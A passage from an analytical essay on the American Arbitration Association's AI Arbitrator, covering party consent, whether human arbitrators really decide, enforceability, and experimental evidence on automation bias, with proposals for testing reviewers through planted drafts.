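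In *From Skeptic to Steward*, construction arbitrator Mike Pipkin describes helping to test the system in 2025. He and other construction lawyers checked its outputs and the logic of each step, and the developers acted on their comments week after week. He reports no results. McCormack said that John Choi, a law professor, had compared the system with a human baseline, that the results were "excellent", and that a white paper would follow. The white paper does not appear to be public. Even a very good result would show only that the software's answers are accurate, not whether arbitrators notice when an answer is wrong.

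The AAA has published no figures on how often its arbitrators change a draft or how long they spend reviewing one. As in the Yukos case, a lack of changes would not by itself prove that an arbitrator read carelessly, but review times would make that easier to judge.

The American Arbitration Association's (AAA) figures on speed and cost are less solid than they look. The product page reports "early results" of 20–25% faster resolution and savings of at least 35%. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same numbers before the launch, as "early testing", so they did not come from decided cases. According to Akin's *International Arbitration*, the AAA also projects that a typical small case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40–50%, which is about twice the reduction on the product page. If both sides use all the time the rules allow, a case takes at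 least 45 business days, or nine weeks, plus the time for comments on the summaries. The projection therefore depends on the parties filing early.

The service had one case in February 2026. By March it had not produced an award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), and there appears to be no later public count. The AAA received almost 12,000 business cases in 2025, according to its *2025 AAA Annual Report*. Both sides have to agree to use the tool, and almost no existing contract mentions it, so the slow start doesn't prove that parties distrust it.

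The AAA has a goal of "tenfold caseload capacity", according to *Modernizing a 100-year-old business model with AI* by McKinsey, which helped to build the system. If the same arbitrators handled ten times as many cases in the same working hours, they would have a tenth of the time for each. The AAA could avoid this by using more arbitrators, and some of the extra capacity may come from cheaper administration.

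The association has also started to extend the technology. In April 2026 Dechert reported that a Resolution Simulator for commercial and construction disputes would launch in June. It takes one party's documents and produces a non-binding forecast of the decision. This is useful for deciding whether to settle, but a company that arbitrates often could also use it to learn which arguments improve the forecast and write its real submissions accordingly. The AI Arbitrator was still limited to construction disputes in June, though the association's home page, *The World's Leading Provider of Dispute Solutions*, has since carried a headline about its "Expansion into Commercial Disputes".

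### What the parties agree to

In *Total Support Management*, the South African court had to infer from a letter and an hourly rate that the parties accepted an assistant's draft. Parties who use the AAA's AI arbitrator expressly agree to a machine's draft in Rule 2(c), so they can hardly complain afterwards that they expected the arbitrator to write the award alone. The argument that they chose a particular person to decide their case is also weaker than usual, because they chose a process and let software select the arbitrator. Since parties to an arbitration may waive reasons altogether, they can presumably accept reasons that a machine wrote.

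But Rule 2(c) also entitles the parties to human review of the preliminary decision. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) made the human arbitrator responsible for "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" it, and the February 2026 version added "revising as needed". The arbitrator could already rewrite any part of the draft under another rule, so the amendment gave no new power, but it makes it harder to argue that the parties had agreed to a formality. If the arbitrator signs without a real review, the parties have not received the procedure they agreed to, and the loser has a ground for setting the award aside.

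This consent may not be well informed. A builder who opts in after a dispute has arisen knows how much money is at stake and may sensibly prefer a quick decision on a $20,000 claim to an expensive one, but doesn't know the system's error rate or how often the human changes the outcome. Consent given in advance is weaker because the rules in force on the filing date govern the case. A company that accepts a clause today may end up with a process that the AAA designs in 2029.

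Consent to an AI arbitrator would be weakest in standard contracts with consumers and employees, who rarely read arbitration clauses and can seldom negotiate them. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the AAA expects to expand into those fields eventually. Before it does, the AAA should require a new agreement between the parties to use the AI arbitrator, made after the dispute arises.

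### Is the reviewer deciding?

Construction lawyers Evenchik, Brauer and Martin describe the service as AI "serving as a finder of fact and law" in *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution*. If that is right, the human is closer to an appeal judge than to an arbitrator. Someone who starts from a complete and plausible award tends to ask whether anything is wrong with it rather than who should win. If two outcomes are defensible, the reviewer may find nothing wrong with the draft even though they would have chosen the other outcome on their own. KJK's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (2026) warns more generally that humans may rely too much on the software's analysis.

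The AAA says that only the human decides. Its 2025 FAQ makes the arbitrator responsible for "detecting and correcting any deficiencies" in the draft, which settles who is to blame for a mistake but describes quality control rather than deciding. The May 2026 post responds to the charge of rubber-stamping by predicting that the arbitrators will be "extra vigilant" because they know they are part of an important experiment. They may well be for the first few awards, but vigilance will be harder to maintain after two hundred good drafts in a row, when the service is no longer an experiment.

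McCormack answered critics by asking, "As opposed to what?" On Michigan's Supreme Court she reviewed about 2,000 applications a year, and in many of them the lower court had ignored an issue. Software that lists every claim and confirms the list with the parties would make that less likely. It might have prevented LaPaglia's complaint that his award never dealt with the defective game. This is a good argument that the tool could improve awards, but not that the human decides them. If the software is better than most arbitrators, the AAA could tell the parties plainly that the software decides and a human checks for errors, and some of them would probably still sign up.

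The platform's design gives the AAA a better answer than any of these. The arbitrator edits the list of issues before the software analyses them, so they can read the documents and form a view before seeing a proposed answer. An arbitrator who does this is in much the same position as Reynolds, who settled his views before Milo wrote the draft. But the editing step appears only on the product page. The rules require the arbitrator to be diligent and to review the draft award, and don't expressly require any work before that review.

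### Enforcement in America and abroad

American courts will probably enforce these awards. The Federal Arbitration Act requires them to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, and Amy Schmitz, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, thinks enforcement is most in doubt when no human signs off. Another professor, David Horton, doubts that a hallucinated citation alone would be enough to overturn an award. State law may be less favorable. A bill that the California Senate approved in January 2026 was intended to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. Whether such a ban would apply to the AAA's service depends on whether a "preliminary decision" counts as a decision. Horton thinks federal law might override a complete ban on AI in arbitration.

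The New York Convention has mattered little so far because the AAA left cross-border features for later, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*. It would matter if a losing builder had its assets in another country. Consent would then help the winner under Article V(1)(d), because the parties agreed to a procedure that included the AI draft. The loser would have to prove, without having seen the draft, that the human arbitrator skipped the review. Under Rule 12, the loser has also promised not to call the arbitrator or any AAA employee as a witness. Comparing the draft with the signed award would show every change the arbitrator made, but a party can get documents from the AAA only if the AAA decides that they are not privileged or confidential.

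Consent is less help against an objection based on public policy. Article V(2)(b) lets a court refuse enforcement on public policy grounds even if neither side raises them, and a court could decide that its own law requires a human to make the decision. In France, where an arbitrator must be a natural person, the human signature would satisfy the formal requirement, but the loser would argue that AI had effectively replaced the arbitrator, and would quote the AAA's phrase "preliminary decision". The winner would answer that the human was free to rewrite everything. Most courts interpret public policy narrowly, so the winner has the better case unless there is evidence that the review was a sham. KJK describes enforceability as largely untested, and the AAA's post lists it among the issues still to be addressed.

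### Who goes first

The table shows the order of work for each of the seven tasks.

| Task | Who does it first | What the human arbitrator does |
|---|---|---|
| Know the record | Software, with corrections from the parties | Reviews the summaries and comments; no express duty to read every exhibit |
| Frame the issues | Software, with comments from the parties | Edits the list before the analysis |
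| Weigh the evidence | Software | Gives feedback on the analysis |
| Choose the outcome | Software | Approves or changes it |
| Form the reasons | Software | Approves, edits or rewrites them |
| Check the sources | Parties, for the summaries of their own authorities | Checks the draft's citations, which the parties can't see |
| Sign and answer for the result | Human | Signs, but cannot be called to testify |

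Signing is the only task that the arbitrator clearly does without the software attempting it first. Framing the issues comes closest, because the arbitrator can still change the list of issues before the software builds an argument on it.

The AAA could change this order without redesigning the service. The platform could withhold its analysis of each issue until the arbitrator had opened the relevant exhibits and typed in a provisional answer with a sentence or two of reasons. That way, the arbitrator would weigh the evidence and choose an outcome before the software proposed one, and the AAA would have a record of how often the arbitrator and the software disagreed. This would use up some of the time the service is supposed to save, though perhaps only an hour or two on a small file with no witnesses.

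## Whether people who review machine drafts exercise their own judgment

The AAA's arbitrators must answer each issue before they see the software's analysis. This is only worth doing if people judge less well after reading a machine's answer. Psychologists have studied two reasons why they might: automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and anchoring, the pull that a first figure, answer or draft exerts on later judgment. Anchoring was part of the reasoning in *DJO v DJP*, and it affects judges too. Thomson Reuters describes a study in which anchoring and other biases affected the decisions of 167 American federal magistrate judges, and a later one in which irrelevant numbers skewed damages and sentences.

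No published experiment appears to have given judges complete draft rulings, some with the wrong outcome, and counted how many of the wrong ones they corrected. The available evidence comes from judges who received much less than a draft, law students who checked files, and doctors who reviewed AI diagnoses and letters.

### Judges who see a risk score

Most research on judges and AI concerns software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear in court. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this research and finds that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In the first randomised trial in working courts (sample of 1,891), judges followed the software's recommendation 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those in the control group.

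The 70% figure is poor evidence of deference, because a judge who would have released most defendants anyway will often agree with software that recommends release. Evidence from Virginia is more useful. Sentencing recommendations there lost influence over time, while one would expect them to gain influence if judges were growing complacent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the research does not suggest over-reliance and should calm lawyers' fears about automation bias.

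That conclusion is reasonable for risk scores but does not apply well to draft rulings, which the review excludes. A score answers one question and gives the judge no reasons to adopt. It also saves almost no work, whereas accepting a forty-page draft can save a week. A judge who ignores scores may still be tempted to accept a finished draft.

### Law students who check a file

The legal experiment closest to reviewing a draft involved default judgments, which courts grant when a defendant never responds. Court staff in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on each debt case, checking more than a dozen requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students reviewed real files. Some used an AI assistant that recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted the supporting documents. These students were 5.3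 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time.

Students who used the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but accepted some that students without it avoided. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant did better than both students without it and the assistant alone, though their lead over the assistant alone was not statistically significant.

This is the best evidence that a human reviewer can improve on an AI's legal work. But the students could check most answers by opening a quoted passage, for example to see whether the complaint gave the date of the last payment. In the turbine dispute, a reviewer could use quotations to confirm what each site engineer said about the meeting, but not to decide which of them to believe.

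The largest experiment with judges tested access to AI rather than the review of drafts. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to different training courses, most of which came with a chatbot called JudgeGPT. Districts where a median share of judges had both the chatbot and training in using it resolved 6.3% more cases. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of the judges' writing did not decline.

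These results are encouraging, but the training steered judges towards improving and summarising text and away from having the chatbot write whole documents. The number of appeals is also an imperfect measure of quality, since a losing party may lack the money to appeal a wrong ruling.

### Doctors who see a wrong answer

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% when the suggestion was correct to 45.5% when it was wrong. The accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

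Bauer cites a crossover study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, both with and without an AI tool. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with the tool to automation bias. This is a share of errors, not of diagnoses, so it does not show that the tool did more harm than good. A clinician who made 20 errors alone and 11 with the tool, five of those 11 from trusting it, would have the same percentage despite making fewer errors with the tool.

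Reviewing an argument is quite unlike choosing a category for a scan. Biro and colleagues (2025) studied a more similar task, reviewing AI-drafted letters. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed draft replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. Epocrates reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately. Yet 75% of the physicians thought the drafts were safe.

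Edits prove that someone read a draft, but not that they tested it. If about two thirds or more of the physicians left an error in place but fewer than half sent the draft untouched, some must have edited a draft and still missed its error. Reynolds likewise revised Milo's draft in *Total Support Management* but missed an issue.

Other studies of drafts are more favourable to human review. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, five of six physicians deleted treatment the AI had invented, and only the least experienced left it in. Most of these errors were visible on the page. *For the record* warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what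 is absent.

There is only weak evidence that the reasons given in a draft judgment help a reviewer find its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received a biased answer from an AI often did not improve their own diagnosis or made it worse, and seeing the AI's reasoning did not reduce the effect. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out.

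That condition probably explains why the law students did well with quotations. It also suggests that arbitrators will check some parts of a draft more carefully than others. In the turbine award, the arbitrator can check a date in seconds but is most likely to skip checking the reasons for accepting one engineer's memory over the other's, because that takes about as long as deciding the point.

### Reaching a view before reading the draft

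Quebec's optional annex includes a question for judges about whether they have formed their own analysis before using a tool. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested a similar safeguard on 150 lay people, who judged guilt from witness statements in three cases. In one case, the supposed AI gave an answer that contradicted the statements. Of the participants who judged this case before seeing the AI's answer, 66.2% got it right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the answer first.

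The benefit did not last once the people who had judged first saw the AI's wrong answer and could confirm or change their verdict. Only 43.2% of them ended up with the right verdict, compared with 34.2% of people who saw the AI's answer first and had the same choice, and the difference was not statistically significant. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, also found no significant difference. Whichever order they worked in, only about 30% reached the right verdict in all three cases where the AI's advice was wrong.

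Few participants adopted the wrong answer. Of the 74 people who judged first in the original experiment, ten accepted it and 32 gave the right verdict, so the remaining 32 must have chosen the middle option, a "medium" probability of guilt. The bad advice mainly made people hedge. A judge deciding whether a contract exists has to answer yes or no, but an arbitrator deciding how many months of delay to blame on the supplier can choose a number in between. If a draft wrongly attributes all five months to the supplier, an arbitrator who would have said three might say four and still believe that they had resisted the draft.

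Other experiments on having people judge first have had mixed results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, as well as Agudo and colleagues, discuss one in which participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend and then saw a computer's prediction. Participants changed their own prediction in only 7% of cases, perhaps because they knew that the program was wrong about a third of the time. According to *AI Watchdog*, in one-off decisions, making people commit to an answer first has reduced automation bias more reliably than giving them explanations. But it also cites a study in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none of three techniques for making them think harder reduced bias from the AI's advice.

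Judging first can also lead to worse decisions when the AI is good. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 physicians to see an AI's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% overall and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. Physicians without AI scored 75%. But those who saw the AI's answer first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so following it usually helped. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how physicians would handle a bad answer.

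Everett and colleagues also noticed signs that the AI's supposedly independent diagnosis leaned towards what the physician had already entered. An arbitrator who enters a provisional view and then asks the same tool for a draft may therefore get back a better-written version of their own opinion. It would be safer to keep the view out of the tool until the draft is finished.

Recording a view first seems worth doing, but it doesn't protect the final decision by itself. In Agudo's experiments, many people who had been right abandoned their answer within minutes. A record makes such a change visible. If the turbine arbitrator holds the supplier responsible for three months in the sealed note but four in the award, the arbitrator can ask which piece of evidence justified the extra month. If the only reason is that the figure in the draft was four, comparing the note with the award has exposed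 a change made without evidence. Agudo and colleagues would go further and have the human decide, the AI give a second opinion, and another person resolve any disagreement.

### Evidence without an answer, or two answers

A tool can also help a judge find evidence without recommending a result. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and others in which 206 law students worked on legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries neither saved time nor improved the work. For the turbine arbitrator, a tool could mark every email about changes to the specifications and leave the arbitrator to read them in context. The tool might mark the wrong emails, but the arbitrator could still see the others, which a summary would leave out.

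Another possibility is to ask for two drafts, one for each side, so that the arbitrator has to choose between them and cannot just sign what arrives. No experiment appears to have tested this. Both drafts could miss the same issues, however, for example by treating late notice as the only one. The arbitrator might also choose the better-written draft, and in an easy case the draft for the weaker side would make a hopeless argument look respectable.

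*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) provides the closest evidence. It tested prompts meant to make people question an AI's plan, with 214 participants reviewing plans for writing tasks. Prompts about the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding mental effort, but participants thought "what if" prompts were more helpful. It would be easy to ask an arbitrator what a draft assumes, though the finding may not carry over, because a writing task is much simpler than an award. Participants' ratings also did not match the prompts' effectiveness, which is a reason not to choose safeguards by asking arbitrators which they prefer.

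### A thousand invented drafts

Courts and institutions can't reliably judge their reviewers by how often they change a draft. Suppose an AI tool writes 1,000 draft rulings, 50 of them with the wrong outcome. The reviewer corrects 20 of the 50 and changes nothing else. The court sees only that the reviewer changed 2% of the drafts, and a very different court could report the same figure.

| Invented court | Wrong drafts | Corrected | Drafts changed | Errors caught | Wrong rulings issued |
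|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 50 | 20 | 2% | 40% | 30 |
| Better drafts, careful reviewer | 20 | 20 | 2% | 100% | 0 |
| Worse drafts, idle reviewer | 200 | 20 | 2% | 10% | 180 |

A real case is just as hard to interpret. Agudo and colleagues report that officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, only 3.2% of the time. Yet fewer than one in five of the prisoners it classed as high-risk went on to reoffend. The officials may well have reviewed its predictions carelessly, but the tool could still have picked out the riskiest prisoners, which would have given them reason to agree with it.

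The problem gets worse as drafts improve. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, notes that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and miss a disproportionate share of them. Time pressure has a similar effect. Patent examiners with less time for each application search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

To measure its reviewer, the court could mix in another 50 drafts with outcomes it knows to be wrong. If the reviewer corrects 20 of these, the catch rate is about 40%. The court can then divide the 20 corrections made to the original drafts by 0.4 to estimate that 50 of those drafts were wrong. The careful reviewer in the table would correct all 50 planted drafts and the idle one about five, although all three reviewers change the original drafts at the same rate.

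The estimate is rough. A reviewer who corrects 20 of 50 planted drafts could plausibly have a true catch rate of about 28% to 54%. For a reviewer who corrects 4 of 10, the range would be about 17% to 69%. A sole arbitrator with a few AI-assisted cases a year could not learn much this way, but an institution could test a group of arbitrators together.

### How to plant an error

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites work on "reliance drills", which test whether reviewers catch errors planted in drafts. The drills only work if the planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones. They should also be fairly rare, because frequent drills would make reviewers unusually alert. A planted draft must never reach the parties, so closed cases are the safest material.

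Many disputes have no single right outcome, so a reviewer who disagrees with the test's author may be right. It is therefore better to test reviewers with planted faults that nobody could defend. The table lists possible faults for the turbine dispute, following the seven tasks.

| Task | What to plant in the draft |
|---|---|
| Know the record | A chronology without the email in which the buyer changed the specifications |
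| Frame the issues | A list of issues that leaves out who caused the delay |
| Weigh the evidence | A statement that one engineer's account is undisputed |
| Choose the outcome | An order for five months' damages after findings that support three |
| Form the reasons | No explanation of why the supplier is excused for two months |
| Check the sources | A real precedent that does not support the point |
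| Sign and answer for the result | Nothing; take the draft away and ask the arbitrator to explain the result |

An invented precedent would be a less useful test, because a citation checker can catch it without human judgment. The missing email is probably the hardest fault to find and the most informative, since arbitrators can notice it only if they have read the file.

Judges may object that a court that scores their reviews could use the scores to pressure them. Publishing only court-wide results would avoid most of that danger. These results would also be more useful to litigants than an assurance that a human checks everything.

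### What if the software is right?

Spamann and Klöhn's experiments give some reason to doubt the invented example's assumption that every change improves the draft. The researchers asked 31 American federal judges to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. The defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation, or an unrepentant one who ridiculed the tribunal. The precedent supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. The defendant's character was legally irrelevant, but it influenced the judges, and they gave the precedent little weight.

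In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o, which followed the precedent regardless of the defendant's character, as law students had. Tests of many other models largely confirmed the result. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up based on a different experiment, the human judges had again paid little attention to the law, but this time neither they nor GPT favoured the more sympathetic side.

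If software applies the law more faithfully than judges do, judges' corrections could make rulings worse. Suppose the reviewer in the invented example also spoils 30 of the 950 correct drafts. The court would then issue 60 wrong rulings, ten more than if the reviewer had signed everything unread. Research on bail gives this some support. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which only a subset did better than the algorithm. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

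A defence of human review that depends on AI being unable to write a competent judgment will not last. That was a fair criticism of the models of early 2025, but today's are far better. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested the earlier models on the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. GPT-4.1 scored up to 88.4% under controlled conditions with access to legal sources, but its written judgment "invented a problem not present in the case".

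Posner and Saran doubt that following precedent made GPT-4o the better judge, because the students also followed it and few people would consider them qualified to be judges. An experienced judge may depart from a precedent because it leads to an injustice. That is a good defence of judges who give precedent less weight, but not of judges who treat a war crimes defendant more leniently for being likeable.

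The experiment tested only part of a judge's work. The facts were agreed and the file contained each side's brief, so nobody had to decide which witness to believe or notice that an email was missing. In the bail study, the judges who beat the algorithm seem to have made good use of information it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The law students in Los Angeles also tended to do better with the assistant than the assistant did alone. Human review is therefore most likely to improve accuracy where the reviewer has information the software lacks or can check its answer against the documents.

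Naito adds that the number of serious mistakes matters as well as the rate. If better software halved the error rate in the invented court but tripled the number of drafts, 75 drafts would be wrong instead of 50, and the same reviewers would have a third as much time to check each draft.

An arbitrator who signs a software-written award without reading it has not given the parties the arbitrator's own decision, even if software is more accurate than arbitrators on every kind of question. But the possibility that software is more accurate is a good reason to test whether reviewers introduce errors as well as whether they miss them. The drafts a court plants to test its reviewers should include some that are known to be right, so that the court can count how many the reviewers make wrong.
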